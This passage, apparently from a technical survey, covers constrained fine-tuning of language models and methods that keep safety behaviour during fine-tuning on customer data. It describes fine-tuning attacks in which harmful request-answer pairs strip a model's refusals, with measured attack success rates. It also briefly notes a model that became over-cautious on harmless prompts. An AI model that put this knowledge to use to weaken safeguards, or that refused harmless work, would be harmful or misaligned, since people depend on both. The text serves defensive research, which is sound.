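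The differences are small. The reported standard deviation of the task loss is 0.3, which seems to describe the variation between test examples. With about 1,700 examples, the standard error of a mean is roughly 0.007, more than three times the smallest gap between the two methods' results. Dhillon and colleagues report no repeated runs and no example-by-example comparison of the methods, which would be more precise. They also wrote the learned-multiplier version themselves and found it hard to tune. The runs show that a barrier can enforce average constraints on a language model with little harm to task performance, but they are weak evidence that it does so better than well-tuned multipliers. The barrier also has its own settings, including the schedule for $\nu$ and the smoothing of the moving average.

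### Constrained training on human preferences

Most work on multipliers for language models is on preference training, which maximises a reward instead of minimising cross-entropy on example responses. This work starts from Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), a method Dai and colleagues published in 2024. Safe RLHF trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, each from people's choices between pairs of answers. It then trains the language model to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold, and adjusts a multiplier on the harm score. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to where it started. This objective does not train the model to reproduce the answers in a task dataset, so results from preference training do not carry over directly to supervised fine-tuning.

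Later methods change how often developers update the multiplier and how many models they must train. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model for a whole pass over the data between multiplier updates, then generated 64 answers to each of 600 prompts to measure safety. They set targets of 3 to 9 points for the average improvement on a safety score, and their method came closer to these targets than an earlier method that computes the multiplier once. In a test with constraints on harmlessness and humour, helpfulness rose by 1.11 points when both thresholds were 0.2 and fell by 0.02 when both were 1.0. The same models guided the training and scored the results, so the gains may be smaller by other measures.

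*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The paper's method trains two models, while Safe RLHF needs three. It outperformed the published Safe RLHF model on one of two test sets and did worse on the other.

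The convergence results for these methods rest on strong assumptions. All three recent analyses, by Zhang and colleagues, by Du and colleagues and in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, require a model that meets the constraints with room to spare. They differ in the rest:

| Analysis | What it proves | Main further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
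| Zhang and colleagues | The duality gap is small, and the model found is close to the best possible | The model class can approximate any distribution of answers closely; each training problem is solved exactly |
| Du and colleagues | A model picked at random from all rounds is nearly optimal and nearly feasible | People's choices follow a standard statistical model; the preference data cover the relevant answers |
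| *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* | The last model ends up near the best one | Every answer keeps a minimum probability; errors in each update are bounded |

Zhang and colleagues make the argument about mixtures precise. If the model could represent every distribution of answers, it could match any mixture and there would be no duality gap. For a real network, their bound on the gap is proportional to how far the network can be from the distribution it should represent. The bound on the error in the constraint grows with the square root of that distance, so making the distance 100 times smaller makes this bound only ten times smaller. Nobody has measured the distance for a large language model.

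Du and colleagues' guarantee for a randomly picked model has the same weakness as alternating between A and C, where the average over rounds meets the constraints but some of the models do not. Du and colleagues leave the extension to neural networks, whose weights make the problem non-convex, to future work. The 2026 analysis addresses the last model directly, but its minimum-probability condition is demanding. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the least likely answer of 200 tokens has a probability of at most $10^{-901}$, and this minimum enters the bound on the remaining error. The experiments in the 2026 analysis deliberately used step sizes large enough to make the plain method unstable. They show that optimistic updates tolerate such step sizes, but do not show that optimistic updates beat plain updates with well-chosen step sizes.

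### Whether constraints should be the default

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They note that in some cases no weight works, and that in others finding one can take repeated training runs. When they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active, they needed seven complete training runs to find a penalty that came within one percentage point of the target.

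They also argue that thresholds improve accountability, because others can check whether a model meets a threshold and see when it is relaxed. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. For example, an auditor can test a company's promise that its assistant follows at most 1% of injected instructions, whereas a weight of 0.3 on a security loss doesn't specify any behaviour to test.

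They also accept that a penalty is better for a mere preference, such as a friendlier tone, where no particular level separates acceptable from unacceptable. They concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, that damping adds more settings, and that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data. They see these problems as reasons to improve constrained methods, since the effect of a penalty is no more certain to carry over to new data, and using one only shifts the difficulty to choosing its weight.

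None of their experiments involved fine-tuning a language model, and the evidence from language models is more mixed. Du and colleagues tested a version of their method with the multiplier fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes it a fixed penalty. This version matched or beat most of the methods they compared. They then continued training the model that had used a multiplier of 2, letting the multiplier adapt and using a separate model to score harm. This improved the results significantly in less than an hour on four processors. A developer who already has a model trained with a fixed penalty could likewise start constrained training from that model.

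## Setting a separate constraint for every training example

A multiplier on an average constraint gives every example in the constraint dataset the same weight. Hounie and colleagues instead give each example its own constraint and its own multiplier, and update that multiplier using only that example's violation. Enforcement is strict in two ways, because training works towards a threshold and applies it to each training example separately.

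In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) had already limited the loss on every training example and reweighted the examples during training. Their formulation had no objective beyond these limits, so any model that met them all was a solution. Hounie and colleagues add an average objective to determine the best of those models.

### An easy ticket and a hard one

Suppose the email assistant's loss on each support ticket must be at most 0.5. After training on the emails alone, the loss is 0.3 on an easy ticket and 0.9 on a hard one. Each unit of weight on a ticket lowers the easy loss by 0.2 and the hard loss by 0.1. The multiplier step size is 4, and the model adjusts fully between updates. (All these figures are invented.)

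An average constraint uses the mean violation to update a single multiplier, as in the algorithm of *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021). The mean loss of 0.6 exceeds the limit by 0.1, so the multiplier rises to 0.4. The higher multiplier lowers the two losses to 0.22 and 0.86. Their mean of 0.54 is still above the limit, so the multiplier rises by another 0.16.

When each ticket has its own multiplier, the hard ticket's multiplier rises to 1.6 because its loss exceeds its limit by 0.4. The loss then falls to 0.74, which is still 0.24 over the limit, so the multiplier rises again to 2.56. The easy ticket's loss is already within its limit, so its multiplier stays at zero.

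| Round | Shared multiplier | Losses (easy, hard) | Separate multipliers (easy, hard) | Losses (easy, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30, 0.90 | 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22, 0.86 | 0, 1.60 | 0.30, 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.19, 0.84 | 0, 2.56 | 0.30, 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.18, 0.84 | 0, 3.14 | 0.30, 0.59 |
| Final | 0.67 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0, 4.00 | 0.30, 0.50 |

The shared multiplier stops rising when the mean reaches 0.5, although the hard ticket is still at 0.83. The easy ticket accounts for two thirds of the total reduction, although it needed no reduction.

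However, separate limits can increase the task loss. A model that meets the limit on every example also meets it on average, so the best model under separate limits can't have a lower task loss than the best model under an average constraint with the same threshold.

In real training, all the tickets share the model's weights, so a change that helps one can hurt another. Hounie and colleagues updated a multiplier only when its example appeared in the current batch, so each multiplier received about ten updates over ten passes through the data.

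### Letting a constraint slip at a price

A few examples may be impossible to fit, or may have the wrong label. If the hard ticket's loss could not fall below 0.9, its multiplier would rise by 1.6 in every round without end and pull the model further and further from its task. Hounie and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed version, in which each example $i$ may exceed the limit $\varepsilon$ by a slack $u_i \ge 0$ at a quadratic cost:

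$$\min_{\theta,\,u} \; L(\theta) + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_i(\theta) \le \varepsilon + u_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the constraint loss on example $i$, and $L$ is whatever average objective the developer has chosen. The parameter $\beta$ sets the price of slack. As *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) explains for an earlier version of the idea, the best slack is the one at which a little more would cost as much as it gained on the objective. The multiplier measures that gain, and the marginal cost of the slack is $2\beta u_i$, so:

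$$u_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{2\beta}$$

(*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) writes the cost as $\tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2$, so it obtains $u = \lambda/\beta$.) For the hard ticket in the example, the final loss is 0.83 when $\beta$ is 1, 0.70 when it is 5 and 0.58 when it is 20. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the loss approaches the original threshold of 0.50. If the loss were stuck at 0.9, a $\beta$ of 5 would hold the multiplier at 4.

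The cheapest slack that satisfies the constraint is exactly the violation, so the relaxed problem is the same as:

$$\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta) + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; \ell_i(\theta) - \varepsilon\right)^2$$

This is a fixed penalty on squared violations. The relaxation is "learned" in that training determines how far each example misses the threshold, but the developer still chooses the penalty's weight in advance. Enforcement is soft because no example has to meet the threshold. The paper's update rule also contains a factor of $\beta$ that is missing from its proof, so the values of $\beta$ in the experiments may not correspond exactly to this weight.

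Hounie and colleagues compare the relaxation to a soft-margin support vector machine. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary and requires every training point to lie on the correct side by a set margin. The soft-margin version allows violations of this requirement but penalises each in proportion to its size.

The choice between a linear and a quadratic penalty on slack matters when labels are wrong. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues prove that a linear penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of slack is equivalent to capping every multiplier at $\gamma$. A mislabelled ticket's weight in training therefore never exceeds $\gamma$, whereas under a quadratic penalty it grows with the violation. The linear penalty also leaves a constraint unrelaxed if its multiplier stays below the cap, while the quadratic penalty relaxes every constraint with a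 positive multiplier. A linear penalty therefore looks safer for data with a few gross errors, but Hounie and colleagues tested only the quadratic one.

Boero and colleagues tried a cap on a classifier that predicts whether a group of language-model agents will solve a coding problem. The problems came from two sources, and examples from the source that was much scarcer in the training data received larger multipliers. With the cap set at 1, accuracy was 10.0% higher on the scarce source than under ordinary training, and 0.7% lower on the other source.

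### Three experiments

Hounie and colleagues applied the method to refusing unsafe requests, choosing when to call a tool, and ranking passages of text:

| Task | Model | Objective (average) | Constraint (every example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | LLaMA-7B | KL divergence from a helpful but unsafe model | A refusal is likely enough on an unsafe prompt and unlikely enough on a harmless one |
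| Tool calling | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and xLAM-2-1b-fc-r | KL divergence from a model trained to call tools | The right behaviour is likely enough and the wrong one unlikely enough |
| Passage ranking | ModernBERT-base | A ranking loss that favours short passages | The right passage outscores each wrong one by a set margin |

In the safety experiment, they first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with ordinary cross-entropy on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples. The resulting model, which served as the reference, answered harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. The constrained stage then used the same Alpaca instructions and about 12,000 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, each paired with a standard refusal.

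The tool-calling data, When2Call, contains 10,500 training examples. For each request, the model may call a tool, ask the user for missing information, say that it lacks a suitable tool, or answer directly. A direct answer counts as a hallucination in this benchmark. The constraints apply to the average log probability per token, so a long answer isn't at a disadvantage.

The ranking task used about 50,000 queries from the MS MARCO search dataset, each with one correct passage and nine incorrect ones. ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that scores text rather than generating it. When a system passes the top passages to a language model, shorter passages save computation, but this helps only if the correct one is among them.

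The objective in the first two experiments preserves the behaviour of a reference model that has already learned the task, rather than minimising plain cross-entropy on the task data. For the email assistant, this would mean ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries, then a second stage that adds the constraints. The experiments do not show whether the method works as well when the model still has to learn the task from example responses.

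### The worst 5% of examples

To measure the tail, Hounie and colleagues took the mean constraint violation over the worst 5% of test examples. The table compares three kinds of training, with the mean objective in brackets. Lower is better for both figures:

| Task | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Pointwise constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 105 (33) | 120 (42) | 2.4 (8.2) |
| Tool calling | 16 (8.16) | 18 (7) | 9.4 (7.5) |
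| Safety | 0.32 (1.9) | 0.31 (0.38) | 0.09 (0.19) |

Pointwise constraints shrank the tail in all three tasks, by about half in tool calling and by more than two thirds in safety.

The fifty-fold difference in ranking is misleading, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes the gaps between them ten times larger without changing the ranking. Hounie and colleagues required average margins of 50 to 100 under the average constraint but margins of only 1 or 3 under the pointwise one, so the models trained under the average constraint learned much larger scores. A fairer comparison divides the tail violation by how far the model beats its constraint on average. This ratio was between 0.9 and 1.9 under average constraints and about 0.4 under pointwise constraints, or up to 0.65, since the paper gives two conflicting tail figures for what appears to be the same run. The tail is still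 shorter under pointwise constraints, but by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 5.

The paper also claims that pointwise constraints gave a lower mean objective than average constraints in all three tasks. Its figures contradict this for tool calling, where the mean was 7.5 (standard deviation 0.5) with pointwise constraints and 7 (standard deviation 1) with average ones, though the two are hard to tell apart. In the other two tasks, the mean was lower with pointwise constraints. On the training data, pointwise constraints cannot achieve a lower mean than average ones if the thresholds are equal and training finds the best model in each case, so the gains must come from different thresholds, incomplete training or differences between the training and test data.

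Hounie and colleagues found that tightening average constraints did not shorten the tail. In ranking, raising the required average margin from 50 to 100 increased the figure for the worst 5% from 112 to 145. They say that increasing fixed penalties did not shorten the tail either, but raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 cut it from 224 to 21. The model with a penalty weight of 10 was still much worse at ranking the correct passage than the pointwise models.

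### From shorter tails to better behaviour

The pointwise safety model refused 99.8% of held-out unsafe prompts. To measure helpfulness, Hounie and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare each model's answers with those of the reference model on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, with a correction for length. A score of 50% means that the two are equally good:

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Win rate against the reference |
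|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0% | 50.0% |
| Pointwise | 99.8% | 45.0% |
| Average, strictest threshold | 100% | 41.2% |
| Average, middle threshold | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| Relaxed, $\beta = 20$ | 73.0% | 46.8% |
| Relaxed, $\beta = 5$ | 21.0% | 49.9% |

Nearly full refusal lowered the win rate by 5 percentage points with pointwise constraints and by about 9 with average ones. The safest version of Safe-DPO, a preference-training method, refused only 74.7% of unsafe prompts and had a win rate of 15.7%.

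The win rates have no error bars, so the pointwise model's four-point advantage over the average-constraint model is uncertain. Hounie and colleagues attribute this advantage to the average-constraint model having moved much further from the reference model, but they report its KL divergence as 5 in one table and 0.17 in the other, which is barely above the pointwise model's 0.15.

The refusal test only checked whether the answer began with a set phrase such as "I'm sorry". It is somewhat reassuring that a separate classifier labelled 96.6% of the pointwise model's answers to another set of prompts harmless, compared with 29.9% for the reference model. The results do not include a refusal rate for harmless prompts that sound dangerous, on which Bianchi and colleagues' model had become over-cautious.

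In tool calling, pointwise constraints made performance more even across behaviours. Hounie and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine how often the model is right when it chooses a behaviour with how often it chooses that behaviour when it should. On requests that needed a follow-up question, the Llama model scored 77.2 with pointwise constraints and 60.2 with average constraints. On requests it could not fulfil, it scored lower with pointwise constraints (79.1) than with average ones (87.1). The mean over three behaviours was 78.5 for pointwise constraints and 74.8 for average ones, but CPO, a preference-training method with a fixed penalty, reached 80.1. On the xLAM model, pointwise constraints scored 83.5, higher than every other method except their own relaxed version, which scored 83.8.

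For ranking, the main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the correct passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on:

| Training | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean length of top three passages (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only (monoBERT) | 0.740 | 73.6 |
| Pointwise, margin 3 | 0.743 | 67.0 |
| Pointwise, margin 1 | 0.727 | 62.1 |
| Relaxed, $\beta = 1$ | 0.678 | 56.1 |
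| Average, margin 90 | 0.638 | 56.5 |
| Relaxed, $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.616 | 51.0 |
| Average, margin 75 | 0.591 | 50.2 |

Pointwise constraints shortened the passages by 9% with no loss of relevance, which no average constraint achieved. The advantage narrowed as the passages got shorter. The strongest relaxation gave a rank score of 0.458 at 43.7 tokens, while an average constraint gave 0.505 at 44.8 tokens.

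### How much the multipliers contribute

Hounie and colleagues apply the augmented Lagrangian to each example separately. While an example exceeds its limit, the weight on its constraint is its multiplier plus $2\alpha$ times its violation, where $\alpha$ is the coefficient of the squared term. In the safety experiment, $\alpha$ was 1,000 and the multiplier step size was 1. If an example's multiplier starts at zero and the example exceeds its limit by 0.1 on every pass, then after ten updates the multiplier is 1 and the squared term adds 200. The multiplier makes up about 0.5% of the total weight. With the settings used for ranking, $\alpha = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, it would make up a third.

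The step-size tests on ranking also suggest that the squared term accounts for most of the effect in the reported runs. With that term, the rank score stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 when Hounie and colleagues cut the step from 0.1 to 0.001, so that the multipliers could hardly change. Without it, the score was 0.711 with a step of 1 and dropped to 0.488 with a step of 0.001, so multipliers alone can evidently work if they change fast enough. A squared penalty on each example, with no multipliers, might have done almost as well as the combination, but the paper does not include that comparison.

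### Whether the limits hold on new inputs

The paper's main theoretical result is that, under mild conditions, the relaxed problem has no duality gap on the training examples. This result does not cover new prompts, and the paper proves no finite-sample guarantee. Boero and colleagues supply part of the missing theory by bounding the error from solving the multiplier problem on a sample. Their bound grows in proportion to the largest multiplier. A very large multiplier means that the solution depends heavily on inputs the sample rarely contains. Capping the multipliers keeps the bound finite but lets some examples exceed their limits.

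Hounie and colleagues encountered this problem in their own experiments. When they first trained the safety model, on the PKU-SafeRLHF-30k dataset, pointwise constraints changed the losses on the training examples but barely changed those on held-out examples. They then switched to BeaverTails and kept only examples that more than two annotators had labelled unanimously, from the three most frequent of its 14 categories of harm. The successful safety result therefore comes from unusually clean and narrow data, and they did not test how the method performs with labels known to be wrong. In another trial, on general preference data, the model trained with pointwise constraints ranked the preferred answer higher on 5% more of the training pairs than a model trained with a competing method, but on no more of the test pairs.

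The models were also small. The largest has about seven billion parameters and dates from 2023, and the tool-calling models have about one billion.

Another drawback of separate multipliers is that they exist only for training examples. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Samples Importance*, replaced them with a small network that computes a multiplier from the example itself. They tested it on making a language model forget selected facts while keeping its other behaviour. The network met the constraints about as well as separate multipliers did, with a lower KL divergence on the material to be kept (0.084 compared with 0.106). On unseen examples, its multipliers helped to identify which constraints would be binding, but their ranking did not correlate with that of separately computed multipliers. A developer therefore could not yet use the network to find the new prompts on which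 constraints will be hardest to meet.

### Memory and time

Each multiplier is a single number, so a million of them at four bytes each take up four megabytes, far less than the text of the examples. They can stay outside GPU memory until training reaches their batch. Training already computes each example's violation along with the loss, so updating the multipliers requires no extra pass through the model.

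In the ranking experiment, one pass over the data took 910 seconds on average with pointwise constraints, 939 with an average constraint and 942 for the model trained only for relevance. These differences are well within the variation between passes. The paper gives no timings for the other two experiments, where training, unlike in the ranking experiment, also needs a reference model's predictions. These must either be computed at each step, which adds computation, or be stored beforehand.

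## Correcting each parameter update to preserve safety

A multiplier rises only after the model has broken a limit. Other methods change the update, either by altering the step computed from the task data or by penalising steps in directions that seem to weaken safety. Researchers developed most of these methods for fine-tuning services, where customers upload data and a provider runs the training. Some of the uploaded examples may pair a harmful request with a harmful answer, and the provider can't reliably find them all. The provider usually has its own small safety dataset, such as harmful requests paired with refusals.

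### Removing the conflict between two gradients

At every step, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute the gradient $u$ of the customer's task loss and the gradient $s$ of a safety loss. If the dot product of the two is negative, a small step that lowers the task loss raises the safety loss. The method then removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety:

$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s$$

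Each update moves the weights in the direction opposite to $u' + \rho s$, where $\rho$ is a coefficient chosen in advance. Suppose a model has only two weights. Training on the task data alone would change them by (1, 1), and the safety loss has gradient (1, 0), so it rises with the first weight. Removing the part of the step that raises the safety loss leaves (0, 1). With $\rho = 1$, the method also adds a step of (−1, 0) to lower the safety loss, so the weights change by (−1, 1).

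SafeGrad has no threshold for safety. The conflict test depends only on the angle between the gradients, and $\rho$ is the weight of a fixed penalty. The safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the safety prompts.

Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on Gemma-3-4B with 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. On average, SafeGrad reduced the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 49.4% with plain fine-tuning to 4.0%, while accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. Mixing 100 safety examples into the training data left 3.1% of answers unsafe when 5% of the data were harmful, but 37.5% when 25% were harmful. However, mixing in 100 examples is equivalent to a penalty weight of about 0.1, a tenth of SafeGrad's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the conflict. When 20% of the data were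 harmful, SafeGrad left 11.7% of answers unsafe with ordinary cross-entropy on refusals as the safety loss and 4.4% with the KL divergence.

### Protecting directions chosen from the original model

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, choose the protected directions before training starts. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the original model and find the strongest directions in each layer's output. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, they pass every change that the adapter makes to the layer's output through a fixed matrix:

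$$C = I - UU^{\top}$$

The correction removes the part of the change that lies along the protected directions. If the protected direction is (1, 0), a change of (0.3, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.5). The restriction applies to every input and needs no penalty weight, but it does not set a threshold for the model's behaviour. The developer chooses how many directions to protect, and the adapter can still alter the model's answers through the rest.

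Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct the adapter once, after training, and need no safety data. For each layer they subtract the weights of the base model from those of its safety-trained version. The difference $V$ gives a projection matrix:

$$P = V\left(V^{\top}V\right)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

If the adapter's update $\Delta W$ and its projection $P\,\Delta W$ are less similar than a set threshold, the projection replaces the update. This test compares only weights, so a model can pass it and still give harmful answers. Hsu and colleagues got a good balance of safety and usefulness by projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

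If $V$ is a square matrix of full rank, as the difference between two fully trained models usually is, $P$ is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues also tried $VV^{\top}$ divided by the size of $V$, which is about 250 times faster to compute and gave slightly safer models. This matrix scales each part of the update by a factor that is larger where safety training changed the weights more, so it is not a true projection. *CSULoRA* (2026) also gradually weakens the parts of an update that are less consistent with safety instead of deleting them.

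Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, apply the same idea during training, with a fixed penalty on the part of the update that $P$ would remove:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\|(I - P)\,\Delta W\|^2$$

If $P$ were exactly the identity, this penalty would be zero, so the method also depends on $V$ not having full rank or on an approximation. Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that updates from harmful data are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction $V$, with a cosine of about 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But almost any two directions in a space of billions of weights are nearly perpendicular, so the penalty also falls on most of the changes that a task needs.

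This did little harm in their own tests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat with 10% harmful data, the average rate of unsafe answers across four tasks fell from 35.5% under plain fine-tuning to 6.9%, and the mean task score rose from 63.1% to 65.6%.

### A pull towards the last safe version

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between a phase of training on safety data and a phase on the customer's data. In each phase they add a fixed penalty on the squared distance from the weights at the end of the previous phase:

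$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{previous}}\|^2$$

While the model trains on the customer's data, a penalty pulls it towards the version that the last safety phase produced. That version changes in every cycle, so the penalty slows drift but does not limit the total distance from the original model, which is the distance that Chen and colleagues' theory covers.

The pull matters most when the provider can run only a few safety steps. On Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful data, 51.6% of answers were harmful without safety steps. Alternation alone lowered this to 48.4% when a tenth of the steps used safety data and 46.0% when half did. Adding the pull reduced harmful answers by up to a further 6.5 percentage points.

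### Slower learning of the first tokens

Refusals depend heavily on the opening of the response, and fine-tuning on harmful data changes the opening fastest. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six gradient steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The safety-trained model gave the first response tokens in those examples a low probability, so those tokens had the largest losses and gradients.

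Their remedy is a loss that reduces a token's influence once training has made the token more likely than it was in the original model. Let $r$ be the token's current probability divided by its original one. The new loss multiplies the token's usual gradient by:

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta_t}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start and falls as $r$ grows, faster for a larger $\beta_t$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ high for the first five tokens and low afterwards. With their settings, a tenfold rise in a token's probability has these effects:

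| Position in the response | $\beta_t$ | Weight left after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 48% |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 2% |
| Sixth onwards | 0.1 | 89% |

The weight never reaches zero, so this is a penalty that progressively slows further change without enforcing a threshold.

Even so, after training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to only 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. On a harmless dialogue-summary task, the method reduced harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.2% and lowered the summary score from 51.7 to 50.1. Accuracy on school mathematics dropped more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, though Gemma-1.1-7B-IT lost no accuracy on the same task.

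The loss suits long answers better than short ones. For the email assistant, a two-token department name lies entirely within the protected opening. If training raised the probability of the second token from 0.3 to 0.9, that token's weight would fall to 20%.

### A limit on how many safety examples get worse

None of these methods sets a threshold for how much safety the model may lose. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) sets one with a chance constraint, which allows the loss to exceed the reference model's by more than $\tau$ on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the safety examples.

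Training keeps an upper bound on that fraction within the allowance, where $\Delta_i$ is the rise on example $i$:

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\right) - \alpha \;\le\; 0$$

The bound is continuous but not differentiable at the point where it becomes positive. In the main experiments, $\tau$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 5%, so each example contributes ten times the increase in its loss, or nothing if its loss has fallen.

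The bound is cautious. Suppose the loss rises by 0.3 on two of 100 safety examples and doesn't change on the rest. The true failure rate is 2%, well within the allowance. But each of the two examples contributes $1 + 10 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 3$, so the average is:

$$\frac{2 \times 3 + 98 \times 0}{100} = 0.06$$

This exceeds 0.05, so the method starts correcting the updates. Five failures would fit within the allowance only if each were barely above 0.1 and no other example had got worse.

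With these settings, the slope of the bound is 10 for every example whose loss has risen, so a rise of 0.001 has the same weight in the gradient as a rise of 3. Entesari and Fazlyab describe the correction as concentrating on examples near or above the threshold, but here it doesn't distinguish them from examples with smaller rises.

At $\tau = 0$, every example on which the model exactly matches the reference counts as a full failure, so the model must improve on the reference to satisfy the bound. In a test on one model and task, however, the rate of harmful answers was similar for values of $\tau$ from 0 to 0.1 (31.1% to 32.3%) and was 35.0% at $\tau = 0.2$.

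### The smallest correction to a step

Let $d_0 = -\nabla L(\theta)$ be the step that the task data call for. The method looks for the step $d$ closest to $d_0$ that satisfies:

$$\nabla g(\theta) \cdot d \;\le\; -\kappa\, g(\theta)$$

The left side is the rate at which the step would change the constraint function $g$. If the model is at the limit, $g$ is zero and the step must not increase it. If the model is within the limit, $g$ may rise at a restricted rate, and if the model is beyond the limit, $g$ must fall. The positive number $\kappa$ sets how strongly the permitted rate depends on the distance from the limit.

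If $d_0$ satisfies the condition, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise, the shortest way to satisfy it is to move against $\nabla g$. Subtracting $\lambda \nabla g$ from the step reduces the left side by $\lambda\|\nabla g\|^2$, and setting this equal to the excess gives a formula for the correction:

$$d = d_0 - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\nabla g \cdot d_0 + \kappa\, g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

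Take the two-weight model again, with a wanted step of (1, 1) and a constraint gradient of (1, 0). At the boundary $g = 0$, and the wanted step would raise $g$ at a rate of 1, so $\lambda = 1$. The corrected step is $(1, 1) - (1, 0) = (0, 1)$. The model keeps all of its movement in the second weight, which doesn't affect safety, and gives up its movement in the first. With $\kappa = 1$, other positions give other steps:

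| Constraint value $g$ | $\lambda$ | Corrected step |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (well within the limit) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| −0.5 (near the limit) | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) |
| 0 (at the limit) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 0.5 (beyond the limit) | 1.5 | (−0.5, 1) |

SafeGrad would take the step (−1, 1) in all four cases if its safety loss had the same gradient. The chance-constrained method corrects a step only as much as the limit requires. It calculates $\lambda$ from scratch at each step, whereas primal-dual training accumulates its multiplier from past violations.

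In the experiments, $\kappa$ is the inverse of the learning rate $\eta$. A step of size $\eta$ changes $g$ by about $\eta \nabla g \cdot d$, which the condition limits to at most $-g$, so the estimated value of $g$ after the step is zero or less. The method therefore chooses the closest step that meets the constraint according to this linear estimate.

### Where the exact guarantee fails

If $g$ and its gradient are known exactly and the steps are infinitely small, a model that starts within the limit stays within it throughout training. This is hard enforcement in the sense that training must respect a stated threshold. Real training loses the exact guarantee because it estimates $g$ and its gradient from a minibatch, which has ten safety examples in these experiments.

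In the earlier case, with two bad examples among 100, about 81% of such batches would contain neither. The estimate of $g$ would then be −0.05, which suggests the model is within the limit. A batch with one bad example would give 0.25, although the true value is 0.01. The correction is therefore absent at most steps and too strong at others. It also ignores how the step affects the 90 examples outside the batch. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to the estimated $g$, which makes violations less likely but does not restore the guarantee.

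They trained with the AdamW optimiser, which may weaken the guarantee further because it rescales the gradient for each weight and averages gradients over past steps. If the corrected direction (0, 1) goes through AdamW, momentum from earlier steps can still move the first weight.

### Three models, three tasks and half the data harmful

Entesari and Fazlyab tested Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentiment classification (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They first made a reference model from each by training it with LoRA on 5,000 BeaverTails prompts with responses labelled safe. They then fine-tuned each reference model for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, and repeated this stage with three random seeds. A separate model judged the answers to 700 new harmful prompts.

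GSM8K is the most informative task because the models had the most left to learn. These are the averages for Qwen-3.5-4B:

| Training | How it protects safety | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| Reference model | – | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SaLoRA | Removes fixed directions | 65.6% | 65.5% |
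| Lisa | Fixed penalty | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SafeGrad | Removes conflicts, fixed penalty | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Safe LoRA | Threshold on weight similarity | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | Fixed penalty | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | Threshold on rises in safety loss | 36.0% | 26.7% |

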